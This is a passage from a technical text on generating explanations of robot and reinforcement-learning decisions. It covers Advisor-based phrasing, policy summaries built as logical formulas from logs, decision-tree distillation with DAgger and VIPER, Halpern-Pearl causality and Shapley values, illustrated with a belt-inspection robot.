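| Above 0.75, up to 1.5 | "want" |
| Above 1.5 | "really want" |

The spoken answer leaves out Advisors whose support is above −0.75 and at most 0.75, in this case ElbowRoom and Convey. The robot begins with Explorer's objection, "Although I don't want to go somewhere I've been", and then gives its decision "to move forward a lot because I want to get close to our target".

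To answer "Why not action 2?", the program compares each Advisor's support for the two actions and includes only differences greater than 1 in either direction. Greedy's support is 1.92 higher for action 4, and Explorer's is 2.22 higher for action 2. The robot replies that action 2 would have taken it somewhere new, but that it felt "slightly more strongly" about action 4 because that action leads closer to the target.

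The program can also report how sure the robot is, using three more measures. Agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the action's total divided by the maximum possible total. Here p = 22/40, so agreement is 0.495, and values near 0.5 count as disagreement. Overall support compares the action's total with the other totals in the same way as before, and is 0.66. Confidence is (0.5 − agreement) × overall support, or about 0.003.

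| Measure | Low values | Middle values | High values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Up to 0.25: "I've got many reasons" | Up to 0.45: "I've only got a few reasons" | Above 0.45: "My reasons conflict" |
| Overall support | Up to 0.75: "don't really want" | Up to 1.5: "somewhat want" | Above 1.5: "really want" |
| Confidence | Up to 0.0375: "not" sure | Up to 0.375: "only somewhat" sure | Above 0.375: "really" sure |
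| Difference in overall support between two actions | Up to 0.75: "slightly more" | Up to 1.5: "more" | Above 1.5: "much more" |

The robot therefore says that it is not sure, because its reasons conflict.

These sentences come straight from the controller's scores, but they can still mislead. Without ElbowRoom, actions 3 and 4 would tie at 12 points each and the robot would choose between them at random, yet the explanation leaves ElbowRoom out. The agreement measure has a worse flaw, because it depends only on the total. If all four Advisors gave action 4 a score of 5.5, the total would still be 22, and the robot would report conflicting reasons even though its Advisors agreed.

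The program explained 107,902 decisions in a simulated office building, taking an average of under 3 milliseconds each. Korpan and colleagues chose the phrase boundaries by looking through thousands of decisions and had not yet tested the explanations on people.

They also suggest running SemaFORR alongside a different controller and explaining that controller's actions with whichever Advisors favour them. Those explanations would sound just as natural, but the other controller would not have used the Advisors' scores.

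### Explain an opaque policy afterwards, or build a readable one?

Researchers call explanations of this kind post-hoc, meaning after the fact. Sado and colleagues note that these explanations need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision, and that one method can therefore serve many different robots. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that this freedom is dangerous and that people should use models they can understand from the start, though she writes mainly about courts and healthcare.

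She mainly criticizes surrogates, which are readable imitations of the original. If a surrogate matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. Any other surrogate is wrong somewhere, and if it is right 90% of the time, the listener can't tell whether a particular explanation is among the 10% that are wrong.

A surrogate can also predict well while using the wrong variable. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, with a model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The same problem could arise with the belt robot if parts that are out of reach always lie in shadow. "Out of reach" and "in shadow" would then predict waiting equally well, even if the network responded only to the shadow. Someone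 would have to shade a part within reach to find out which one the network responds to.

Rudin rejects the common defense that opaque models perform better, calling it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful variables. For example, three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs.

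In a partial parallel from robotics, He and colleagues built a lookup table that finds the training image most similar to the current one and replays the movement recorded with it. On fairly small datasets, it matched a diffusion policy with 0.34% of the computing time and 0.85% of the memory. An engineer can trace every movement back to a demonstration, although a trained network still measures how similar the images are.

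The best argument for post-hoc explanation is that many robots have no readable policy that works as well as the opaque one. Rudin's strongest examples use ready-made variables such as age, which a camera image lacks. Her objection that a surrogate can disagree with the original model also doesn't apply to every post-hoc explanation. To answer "Would you have inspected if the part had been closer?", a program can run the robot's actual policy on state 111. The answer is true of the policy, but only for the state the program tried, and a network that works from images would need a realistic picture of the closer part.

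Rudin is right about the belt robot, because one line of code can handle its three yes-or-no variables and there is no reason to use a network. When a robot needs a network to see, engineers can sometimes limit the network to producing D and R and leave the choice of action to a readable rule. The worker can then get an exact explanation of why the arm waited, and only a technician who wants to know why the camera missed a part has to study the network.

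## Stating the conditions under which the robot takes an action

The belt robot's rule is a single line of code, but in most controllers the conditions for an action are scattered through a large program or hidden in a neural network's weights. An engineer has to recover them before the robot can cite them. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, do this by logging what the robot does and condensing the log into a logical formula. Another method is to train a decision tree to imitate the policy and read the conditions off the tree. Neither method examines how the controller computes its action, so both work with ordinary code, tables of learned values and neural networks.

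### From the robot's code to a log

An engineer first marks the functions in the robot's program that start an action and the variables that describe the situation. For the belt robot, the functions start an inspection or keep the arm still, and the variables are the feed signal, the camera software's confidence score and the distance reading. Whenever the program calls a marked function, a logging routine stores the function's name and the current values of the marked variables. After a few shifts, the log shows how often the robot took each action in each state.

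Someone who knows the program must choose what to mark. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, list this among the method's constraints. An unmarked variable cannot appear in an explanation, even if the controller relies on it heavily.

The log also has to contain more than one action. If a robot has only ever waited, nobody can tell from its log what makes it wait. *ReShap* (2026) fits simple, readable models to programs that play Atari games. In two of the games, the recordings of one program contained fewer than two different actions, so the researchers had to leave out one of their models.

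### Predicates

The robot needs words to describe a logged value such as a distance of 95 centimetres, so the engineer writes predicates. These are yes-or-no tests on the state, each with one phrase for yes and another for no.

| Predicate | Test | Phrase if true | Phrase if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Feed signal is 1 | "the feed is on" | "the feed is off" |
| D | Confidence is at least 0.8 | "I have detected a part" | "I have not detected a part" |
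| R | Distance is at most 80 cm | "something is within reach" | "nothing is within reach" |

A reading of feed 1, confidence 0.93 and distance 95 becomes the row 110. The predicates' thresholds should match the controller's. If the controller stops the arm at 75 centimetres and the predicate uses 80, a part at 78 centimetres will count as within reach even though the robot does not act on it.

Predicates can also help people ask questions. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents a tool that lets users combine predicates to describe behavior over time, then search recordings for clips that match, such as those in which the agent never moves up. For robots that work from camera images, a neural network may have to learn the predicates first.

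### Shortening the rows to a rule

Suppose a worker asks, "When do you wait?" The program collects every row in which waiting is the robot's usual action, meaning the one it takes most often in that state. If the arm sometimes rests after a failed attempt, the log might show 200 inspections and 4 waits in state 111, but the usual action there is still to inspect.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to teams of robots and included every state in which the action had occurred at least once. With those four waits in the log, their version would list all eight states, and the answer would be "always".

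Seven rows remain when the usual action is the test. Reading them out would be accurate but tedious, so the program shortens them with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for simplifying logical formulas.

1. Merge any two rows that differ in exactly one digit, and replace that digit with a dash. For example, 110 and 100 become 1–0, because the robot waits whether or not it has detected a part. The seven rows give nine such patterns.
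2. Merge the patterns in the same way if their dashes are in the same place. For example, 1–0 and 0–0 become ––0. This leaves three patterns: ––0, –0– and 0––.
3. When nothing more will merge, keep the smallest set of patterns that covers every row. Only ––0 covers 110, only –0– covers 101 and only 0–– covers 011, so all three stay.

Each remaining pattern is a clause, a set of conditions that must all hold. The robot takes the action if at least one clause is true. The program looks up the phrases and puts them into the template "I [action] when [clauses]", which gives "I wait when the feed is off, I have not detected a part or nothing is within reach."

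Shortening the formula takes much more computation as the engineer adds predicates. Boggess and colleagues report that its worst-case complexity grows like 3ⁿ / ln n for n predicates, which is about 26,000 for ten predicates and 1.2 billion for twenty. The usual substitute is ESPRESSO, a program from circuit design that finds a short formula quickly but does not guarantee the shortest one.

### How missing states change the rule

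The log limits how good the formula can be. Suppose the worker asks "When do you inspect?" after the robot has encountered only four states. It inspected in 111 but not in 110, 100 or 000.

| Log | Shortest rule for inspecting | States where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 111 (inspect); 110, 100, 000 (no inspection) | R | 101, 011, 001 |
| The same, plus 011 (no inspection) | F and R | 101 |
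| The same, plus 101 (no inspection) | F, D and R | None |

The first rule is "I inspect when something is within reach". It fits every entry in the log, because R was true when the robot inspected and false the other three times. The algorithm produced this rule by merging 111 with 101, 011 and 001. The robot had never been in those last three states, so the algorithm could count them as inspections if this made the formula shorter.

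A million entries from those four states give the same rule as four entries, but a single entry for 011 disproves it.

Sometimes several short rules fit the log equally well. If the log contains only 111 and 000, the rule could be "the feed is on", "I have detected a part" or "something is within reach". A detail of the program, such as the order of the variables, then determines which one the worker hears. A better program would check for ties and report them.

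Hayes and Shah's own inspection robot shows the same kind of gap. Its summary of when it inspects leaves out part detection, but its answer to "why didn't you inspect?" includes it. A log like the second one in the table would produce such a summary. Such a log could easily arise because, in normal operation, an object within reach of the arm is nearly always a part that the camera has recognised. A worker who heard only the summary would have no reason to suspect the camera when the robot ignored a part.

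A rule is an overstatement if it covers states in which the robot doesn't take the action. For example, "I inspect when something is within reach" leads the worker to expect inspections that won't happen. A rule is an understatement if it leaves out states in which the robot does take the action. "I wait only when the feed is off" is one, since the arm also waits for parts that are out of reach.

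An engineer can avoid the overstatement in the first log by setting the algorithm to treat unseen states as states without the action. It then returns the full rule, F, D and R, from the same four entries. But with this setting, the answer to "When do you wait?" becomes "when nothing is within reach and either the feed is on or I have not detected a part". That answer omits four of the seven waiting states: 101, 011, 010 and 001.

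If an engineer can run the policy away from the belt, the better remedy is to feed it the four missing states and record its actions. This takes seconds for eight states. Twenty predicates give about a million combinations, too many to build in practice, but the engineer can still test the states that a proposed rule covers but has no evidence for. For the rule "R", those are 101, 011 and 001, and testing any one of them would show that the rule is wrong.

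### Answering "Why didn't you?"

Hayes and Shah's program finds what was missing by comparing the current state only with nearby states in which the robot takes the action. A simple measure of nearness is the number of predicates that differ.

Boggess and colleagues also use the shortening algorithm for this. They give it the current state as the only row to cover and the states where the action occurs as the rows to exclude. If the current state is 110 and the action occurs only in 111, the result is "nothing was within reach".

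In state 100, where the answer has to cite both D and R, an algorithm that looks for the shortest formula can leave one out. Either condition alone is enough to tell 100 from 111, so the shortest answer contains only one. The program should instead list every difference from the nearest state in which the robot inspects. A sample answer from Boggess and colleagues' user study does include both missing conditions, explaining that two robots leave an obstacle where it is because neither has detected it.

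### Building an answer to "Why did you?"

Hayes and Shah have templates for "When do you...?", "Why didn't you...?" and "What do you do when...?", but none for "Why did you do that?" An answer to that question is easy to build from the rule for the action.

1. Look up the action and the state in the log.
2. Work out the rule for that action, as for a "when" question.
3. Keep the clauses that were true in the logged state.
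4. Put their phrases into the past tense and fill in "I [action] because [clauses]".

For the inspection at 10:42, the rule has a single clause and the state was 111. The answer is "I inspected because the feed was on, I had detected a part and something was within reach."

The robot waits if any of the rule's three clauses is true, so its explanation depends on the logged state. In state 110, only "nothing is within reach" was true, so the robot cites that alone. In state 100, two clauses were true, and the robot can say "I waited because I had not detected a part and nothing was within reach. Either would have been enough." Without the second sentence, the worker might think that solving one of the problems would start the arm.

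If no clause was true, as when the arm waits in state 111 after a failed attempt, the program has no condition to give as a reason. It should answer "I waited, although I usually inspect in this situation", so that a technician knows to look for a cause other than F, D and R.

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) objects that the answers in the multi-robot version look like explanations of a single decision but describe likely behaviour rather than one particular run. Step 3 also deals with this objection, because choosing the clause from the logged state ties the answer to the moment the worker asked about. The same work concludes that people can rely on these explanations because they come directly from the module that produces the behaviour. That is too generous, because the program builds them from recorded samples of the behaviour, which can lead to a false rule even when the samples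 contain no errors, as in the first log above.

### When the predicates can't separate two states

Suppose the engineer forgot the predicate for the feed. States 111 and 011 then share the row "part detected, something within reach". The robot inspects in one state and waits in the other, so no formula built from D and R can be correct for both.

If the program bases its rule on the robot's usual action, the rule will fit whichever feed state is more common. With 200 inspections while the feed was on and 15 waits while it was off, the program produces the rule "I inspect when I have detected a part and something is within reach". This rule is wrong in 15 of 215 cases, all of them during stoppages, when a worker is likely to ask. More data won't correct this error, though it can correct a rule drawn from an incomplete log.

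*Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language* (2018) describes the same problem in a robot that moves between a charging station and a pick-up area. The sentence "the robot moves south when north of pick-up area" may be true in one position and false in another, because both are labeled "north of pick-up area".

An engineer can find such cases by listing every row for which the log shows more than one action. The raw values behind the row often differ from one action to another, and the engineer can add a predicate for that difference. If nothing in the log distinguishes the actions, the robot should say only that it "usually" inspects.

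Topin and Veloso leave less to the engineer's judgement. Their program groups recorded states by action and then keeps splitting the groups on whichever yes-or-no feature matters most for future reward. Within a group, the importance of a feature f is

I(f) = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀p₁)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states where f is false and where it is true, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of such states. The program ignores the sign when it compares features.

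Suppose the belt robot's seven waiting states are equally common. Suppose also that in state 110 the belt is certain to bring the part into range at the next step, and that the other six states are worth nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, state 110 is worth 0.9 × 8.8 = 7.92 points. The importance is 1.31 for both F and D and 0.98 for R, so the program splits on F and D, in either order, which leaves 110 by itself. The robot can then distinguish waiting for a part that is on its way from waiting with nothing expected, even though the action is the same. Someone still has to supply the yes-or-no features, but the program works out which of them matter.

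### Tests of the method

Hayes and Shah tried their system on a delivery task, a pole-balancing task and the inspection task. The system produced descriptions for controllers that used ordinary conditional code, a learned table or a deep network. In the inspection task, they planted a fault and diagnosed it from the robot's answers.

The paper's abstract says that the system helps non-experts diagnose faults, but no one other than the researchers used it. The tests show that the program can produce suitable sentences, but not whether those sentences would help a worker find the fault.

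Boggess and colleagues did test people, using simulated robot teams that rescue victims, fight fires and clear obstacles. They first applied the method to teams almost unchanged, but it was too slow for larger teams. In the rescue task, three robots with six predicates each give 18 true-or-false values, and the program answered a "when" question in 72 milliseconds. With four robots, it had found no answer after an hour. Answers could also include irrelevant conditions. According to one, the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and a ground robot does not detect the fire. This answer omitted that a rescue requires a drone and a ground robot to work together.

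To solve this, they had an engineer specify which robots, predicates and joint actions matter for each task. Answering the four-robot question then took 31 milliseconds. In a study with 116 participants, people correctly answered 5.2 of 6 questions about the robots' behaviour with the filtered explanations and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones.

The comparison is stronger evidence that the unfiltered explanations were bad than that the method is good. If all the questions followed the published samples, four were yes-or-no and two offered five actions, so guessing would score about 2.4. The unfiltered explanations were therefore of almost no use. The filter may also hide the fault someone is looking for, because the explanation will leave out anything the engineer considers irrelevant, even if the robots have learned to react to it.

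*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) extends the method to robots that each act on their own observations without a shared clock. The logs of such a team may not show whether task B came before or after task C. When the order is unknown, the program marks the condition as uncertain and uses "may", as in "task B *may* need to be completed". In a study, 21 participants predicted the robots' behaviour better with these answers than with separate explanations for each robot that a program had joined together.

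How much the new program helps depends on how much remains uncertain. For nine robots with seven rescue tasks, it listed 9 definite and 2 uncertain conditions, compared with 54 from the joined explanations. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, it listed 153 conditions, all uncertain, which is too many to be of much use.

A single robot with an incomplete log could also use the word "may". After the first four states, the belt robot could say "I inspect when something is within reach. The feed may also have to be on, and I may have to detect a part." Both of these possible conditions were true at every inspection so far, and no logged state with something in reach shows whether they are necessary.

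### Training a decision tree to imitate the policy

A decision tree reaches an action through a series of tests. For the belt robot, one correct tree is:

1. Is something within reach? If not, wait.
2. Has the camera detected a part? If not, wait.
3. Is the feed on? If not, wait. If so, inspect.

A standard method such as CART builds a decision tree from recorded states and actions. At each branching point, it picks the test that best separates the actions, then repeats this within each branch. It also chooses thresholds, such as "distance at most 80 cm", so nobody has to turn the readings into yes-or-no values first.

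CART trained on the four-state log makes the same mistake as the formula. The test "is something within reach?" separates the one inspection from the three other entries, so the tree stops there. But the usual way of training such trees goes beyond a fixed log by using the policy as a teacher that can give the right action for any state.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the procedure, called DAgger, for any program that learns by imitation. With a tree as the learner, it works like this:

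1. Run the policy, record its states and actions, and train a tree on them.
2. Let the tree control the robot, usually in simulation, and record the states it gets into.
3. Look up what the policy would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new tree on all the data, and repeat from step 2. At the end, keep the tree that does best on fresh runs.

The second step is needed because mistakes compound. An imitator that steers a car slightly wrong reaches a part of the road the teacher never visited, where it has learned nothing and will probably steer worse. Ross and colleagues show that an imitator with an error rate of ε on the teacher's own states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that is up to 100 mistakes, or one at every step. DAgger's guaranteed limit on mistakes grows with T instead of T², but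 it relies on mathematical conditions that decision trees don't meet.

Compounding errors matter less when the tree only explains the robot's actions, because the original policy stays in control. DAgger is still useful because it adds unusual states to the data, and those are the states workers ask about.

### Giving costly mistakes more weight

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that DAgger produced much larger trees than necessary, because it treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Their version, VIPER, draws its training examples in proportion to how much the worst action would cost in each state:

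weight(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

With the belt robot's rewards and γ = 0, waiting in state 111 would earn 8.8 points less than inspecting, so the state's weight is 8.8. In each of the other seven states, the policy waits and earns 0 points, while a failed attempt would lose 2, so the weight is 2. If all eight states are equally common, 111 makes up 8.8 / 22.8 = 39% of the training examples instead of 12.5%. A small tree will therefore classify 111 correctly before it uses tests for anything else.

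To get a perfect score on the video game Pong, with seven numbers describing the ball and paddle, VIPER needed a decision tree with 769 nodes (tests and end points), and DAgger needed one with 7,967. Pole balancing took three nodes, one test and its two outcomes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that even VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size.

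VIPER's smaller trees can be less accurate as explanations. VIPER puts little weight on copying the policy in states where the choice of action hardly affects the reward, so its tree may choose different actions there. Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme case for a different purpose. One imitator agrees with the teacher policy in all but one of the states it passes through and receives no reward. Another disagrees in all but one and receives almost the full reward. VIPER favors the second imitator, which is the better controller but would nearly always be wrong as an explanation of the teacher's actions.

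### Reading the path

The program explains an action by following the logged state through the tree and reporting the tests it passes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) does this live for a pole-balancing controller, displaying the path behind each action. A language model can reword the result. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports fewer invented statements when the language model works from a compact representation of behaviour.

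Paths and clauses can give different reasons for the same action, even when the tree and the formula agree in every state.

| State | True clauses in the waiting rule | Path through the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | Nothing within reach | Nothing within reach |
| 101 | No part detected | Something within reach, no part detected |
| 100 | No part detected; nothing within reach | Nothing within reach |
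| 011 | Feed off | Something within reach, part detected, feed off |

In state 011, the path gives "I waited because something was within reach, I had detected a part and the feed was off." The first two conditions are reasons to inspect, so the answer is absurd. In state 100, the path ends at the first test, so the answer omits a relevant condition, the missing part. A tree that tests D first would cite the missing part and leave out reach. All three predicates separate the eight states equally well, so the order of the tests is arbitrary.

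A program can correct the first fault by removing each condition that does not affect the action. In state 011, the robot waits regardless of D and R, so only "the feed was off" remains. The program can correct the second fault by checking the tests that the path skipped and reporting any that would also have kept the arm still.

Paths also need variables that mean something to people. *ReShap* tested participants on a tree with questions that gave values such as "Feature 2 = 6909.615". A person can follow such a tree and still not understand why the program acted. A tree for a robot therefore needs phrases just as the formula does, though an engineer can write them after training. Adding a new variable sometimes helps too. Each test in an ordinary tree checks one variable, but whether a leaning pole is about to fall depends on both its angle and its speed. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning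 via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* gives its tree a combined variable called "Pole_Urgency", so that one test can replace many.

### How large the trees become

A single path stays fairly short even in a large tree. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) trained trees on 100,000 recorded decisions with 50 variables each. Trees limited to 15 tests per path had about 1,800 tests in total, and those limited to 20 had about 4,200. Nobody could take in a whole tree of either size, but an explanation of one action would contain at most 15 or 20 conditions, which is still far more than the worker wants. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly notes that VIPER's trees always yield a rule for an action, although people can't work through the deep ones themselves.

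Harder tasks need larger trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) limited its trees to a size of 1,024 and compared their scores with those of the original networks.

| Task | Tree size | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing (Bastani and colleagues) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Running "half-cheetah" (Bastani and colleagues) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |
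| Pole balancing (*Decision-tree pruning*) | Up to 1,024 | 488 | 500 |
| Running "half-cheetah" (*Decision-tree pruning*) | Up to 1,024 | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Two-legged walker (*Decision-tree pruning*) | Up to 1,024 | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| Landing a spacecraft (*Decision-tree pruning*) | Up to 1,024 | 233 | 149 |

The smaller trees do about as well on pole balancing but much worse on running and walking, where the robot has to control several joints precisely. The two works use different networks, so the half-cheetah rows don't isolate the effect of tree size, but they are consistent with the view that such movements need trees with thousands of nodes.

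A tree's score is not a reliable measure of how well it explains the network. In the spacecraft row, the tree did better than the network it was supposed to imitate, so it presumably chose different actions in some states. A tree that matches the network's score can also act differently. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree that played a simplified Pong perfectly in 50 test games, as the network did. A mathematical check then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The network does not fail from that position, so an explanation based on the tree would describe a mistake that the network doesn't make.

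A more direct measure is fidelity, the share of states in which the tree picks the same action as the policy. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports 78.3% fidelity for a tree with 100 end points that imitates a controller for an electricity grid. In more than one state in five, the tree's path therefore leads to an action that was not the controller's first choice. A forest of 100 much larger trees agreed with the controller in only 63.3% of states, so adding size does not always help. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that MoËT, a successor to VIPER, does better than VIPER on both fidelity and reward.

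The program can catch many of these errors by comparing the action at the end of the path with the action in the log. If they differ, it withholds the explanation. This check does not catch a tree that reaches the right action through the wrong conditions, such as one that tests for shadow when the network responds to distance.

### Choosing between a formula and a tree

| | Formula from a log | Imitating tree |
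|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Marked code, a varied log, and predicates with phrases | A policy that engineers can run on chosen states, usually a simulator, and named variables; VIPER also needs Q values or action probabilities |
| When it breaks | Important states are missing, predicates merge states with different actions, or there are too many predicates | The movements need a very large tree, the tree disagrees with the policy, or its paths contain needless tests |

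A formula suits robots that, like the belt robot, choose among a few named steps based on a few conditions. Its clauses are short, and an engineer doesn't need to build a simulator to add it to a machine that is already running. A tree is better when the policy depends on exact readings and nobody knows the right thresholds in advance.

An engineer can also combine the methods by taking thresholds from the tree, such as 80 centimetres for reach, and turning them into predicates, each with its own phrase. The program then builds the formula from those predicates and runs the real policy on any state that is not in the log.

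## Finding which state variables made the difference

A program can extract the reasons for one action from a formula or tree that covers many states. It can also examine the action directly by changing part of the logged state, running the policy on the altered state and checking whether the action changes. This second method does not require a complete log or an accurate imitation of the policy, but engineers must be able to run the policy on made-up states.

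### Changing one variable at a time

The simplest test changes each variable in turn and leaves the others as they were.

| Logged state and action | Change F | Change D | Change R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111, inspect | 011: wait | 101: wait | 110: wait |
| 110, wait | 010: wait | 100: wait | 111: inspect |
| 100, wait | 000: wait | 110: wait | 101: wait |

In state 111, changing any one variable stops the inspection, so the answer cites all three. In state 110, only changing R makes the robot inspect, so the answer is "nothing was within reach". Each entry in the table is a counterfactual, a claim about what the robot would have done if one variable had been different. Lawyers use such claims in the but-for test, by which the feed was a cause of the inspection if the robot would not have inspected without it.

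The test is quick because twenty yes-or-no variables take only twenty runs of the policy, while a complete table would have more than a million rows. The test can also account for the alternative action by keeping only the changes that lead to it.

The test fails in the last row. In state 100, the robot keeps waiting if only one of the two missing conditions is corrected, so the test identifies neither condition as a reason for waiting, even though both are.

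### When either condition is enough

Suppose an engineer adds a safety rule that makes the belt robot pause if a person is near or the gripper reports a fault. Both conditions are true, so the arm pauses. If the person steps back or someone clears the fault, the other condition still keeps the arm paused, so again neither change alone makes a difference.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published an influential definition of actual causes, meaning the causes of one particular event, such as this pause. Their definition, published in 2001 and revised in 2005, covers such cases. Halpern revised it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which compares the three versions. All three describe the world with variables and equations. Here the variables are P for "person near" and G for "gripper fault", and the equation is pause = P or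 G.

In the 2015 version, a set of conditions is an actual cause of an event if it meets three requirements:

1. The conditions held and the event happened.
2. If the conditions had been different, the event would not have happened. In checking this, one may hold any of the other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two requirements.

P alone fails the second requirement, because G was true and has to stay true. Changing P and G together lets the arm move, so the pair is the cause and each condition is only part of it.

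The 2005 version also allows the remaining variables to be given imagined values. If G had been false, P would have determined whether the arm paused, so P is a cause by itself, and so is G. To exclude irrelevant causes, this version adds that the arm must still pause when P keeps its actual value, whichever of the imagined changes are made. Halpern and Pearl tightened this condition after a counterexample in which one man loads a gun that nobody fires and another shoots a prisoner with a different gun. The 2001 version counted loading the unused gun as a cause of the prisoner's death.

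Halpern compares the versions using a forest fire in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If the fire needs both, each is a cause in every version. If either alone is enough, each is still a cause in the 2005 version, but only the two together are a cause in the 2015 version.

The 2015 version suits robot explanations better because it separates situations that call for different responses. In state 111, the program finds three single causes, so removing any one of them would stop the inspection. For the paused arm, it finds one cause made up of two conditions, so someone has to deal with both. The robot can say "I paused because a person was near and the gripper reported a fault. Either would have been enough." The 2005 version lists single causes in both situations, so the robot would need a separate check before saying that either condition would have been enough.

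When the state variables don't affect one another, applying the 2015 definition takes only a simple search. The program tries single variables, then pairs, then triples, skipping any set that contains a cause it has already found. In state 100, it finds the pair D and R. Twenty yes-or-no variables give 20 single changes, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so the search stays manageable if it can stop at small sets.

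### What is normal, and what the model leaves out

The equations don't settle every case. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to poison it, and the intended victim survives. Survival requires either no poison or an antidote, and both conditions hold, so the equation has the same form as the pause rule. Under the 2005 version, the antidote is a cause of survival, which most people would reject.

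*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) concludes that causality must involve more than equations, and adds a theory of what normally happens. In a version Halpern later developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, an imagined situation counts only if it is at least as normal as the real one. Poisoned coffee without an antidote fails this test, so the antidote is no longer a cause. For the paused arm, the imagined situation, with nobody near and a working gripper, is more normal than what happened, so both conditions remain causes.

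The result also depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose the controller checks for a person first and checks the gripper only if nobody is near. An engineer might add a variable for "the gripper check stopped the arm", which is false here because the controller never checked the gripper. If that variable stays false and the person leaves, the arm moves. "A person was near" is then the only cause in all three versions.

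Halpern changes the forest-fire model in the same way and considers the new result an advantage, because the extra variable shows which details of the fire matter to whoever built the model. Here the result would mislead the worker at the belt, since "I paused because a person was near" suggests that the arm will move once the person steps back, and it won't. A model for explaining actions from state variables should therefore leave out the order of the checks, which belongs in an internal account.

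### Causal models of a robot's decisions

Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, apply the 2005 definition to Markov decision processes. Their model for state variables has three layers. The variables determine the state, and the state determines the action according to a fixed policy. A program called MeanRESP then searches for sets of variables that caused the action and gives each set a responsibility score:

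ρ = σ / (t × (1 + β))

To test a variable, the program first changes only that variable and keeps all the others at their logged values (β = 0). If no new value changes the action, the program also alters one other variable (β = 1), then two, and so on until it finds a change. The number of settings of the other variables that it tries is t. For each usable setting, it works out the share of the tested variable's possible values that change the action, and σ is the sum of those shares.

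In state 111, one of F's two values stops the inspection, so σ = 0.5, t = 1 and β = 0. F, D and R each score 0.5. For a robot whose only variables are P and G, the program finds no variable that makes a difference at β = 0. At β = 1 it tries both values of G, and P makes a difference only when G is false. P and G therefore each score 0.5 / (2 × 2) = 0.125. These scores are lower because neither condition determined the outcome alone.

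The researchers tried the method on a simulated robot that crosses a grid and can break down. Its state variables are its position, the time left before a failure and whether the square is normal, dangerous or suitable for repairs. In one scenario, the robot turns left with two steps remaining before it fails. The method ranks the time to failure first (0.85), followed by the position (0.68) and the normal square (0.60). Ranking the time first makes sense, because the robot would break down if it headed straight for another goal. The same framework can also look for causes among rewards and later states, which matter when explaining an action by its expected results.

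Nashed and colleagues recruited 189 people from the United States and Canada for a user study. Participants watched three clips of a simulated car on a highway and ranked seven explanations of each manoeuvre. Four came from the causal method, using state variables, rewards, transition probabilities or the values of future states, and three came from earlier methods that use rules of thumb. All seven had the form "The car [action] because [reasons]".

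Causal explanations from state variables and from future values tied for first in participants' preferences. An earlier method's explanations from state variables came next, ahead of causal explanations from rewards and transition probabilities. Participants preferred causal explanations to the earlier method's, whether these drew on state variables, rewards or transition probabilities. They also preferred state variables to rewards and transition probabilities overall, whatever their age, gender or driving habits.

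In one example, the earlier method's explanation was that the car moved right "because the car was in the left lane". The causal explanation added that a collision in the left lane was an estimated two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. Participants may have preferred the causal explanations simply because they contained more useful facts. Participants also only ranked the explanations, so the study doesn't show whether causal ones help people predict what the car will do.

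The exact method becomes slow as the state grows. In the worst case, each added variable at least quadruples the running time. The researchers suggest limiting how many other variables the program may alter, or trying a random sample of settings, though either shortcut can miss causes.

### Sharing out the credit with Shapley values

Attribution methods give each state variable a number for its contribution to the action. The most carefully defined of these numbers are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate them with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a bill needs a simple majority to pass. Any two parties can pass a bill together but none can alone,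 so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, even though C has only two seats.

For a robot, the state variables take the place of the parties. Let v(C) be the probability of the action when only the variables in the set C are known. The Shapley value of variable i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i added) − v(C) ]

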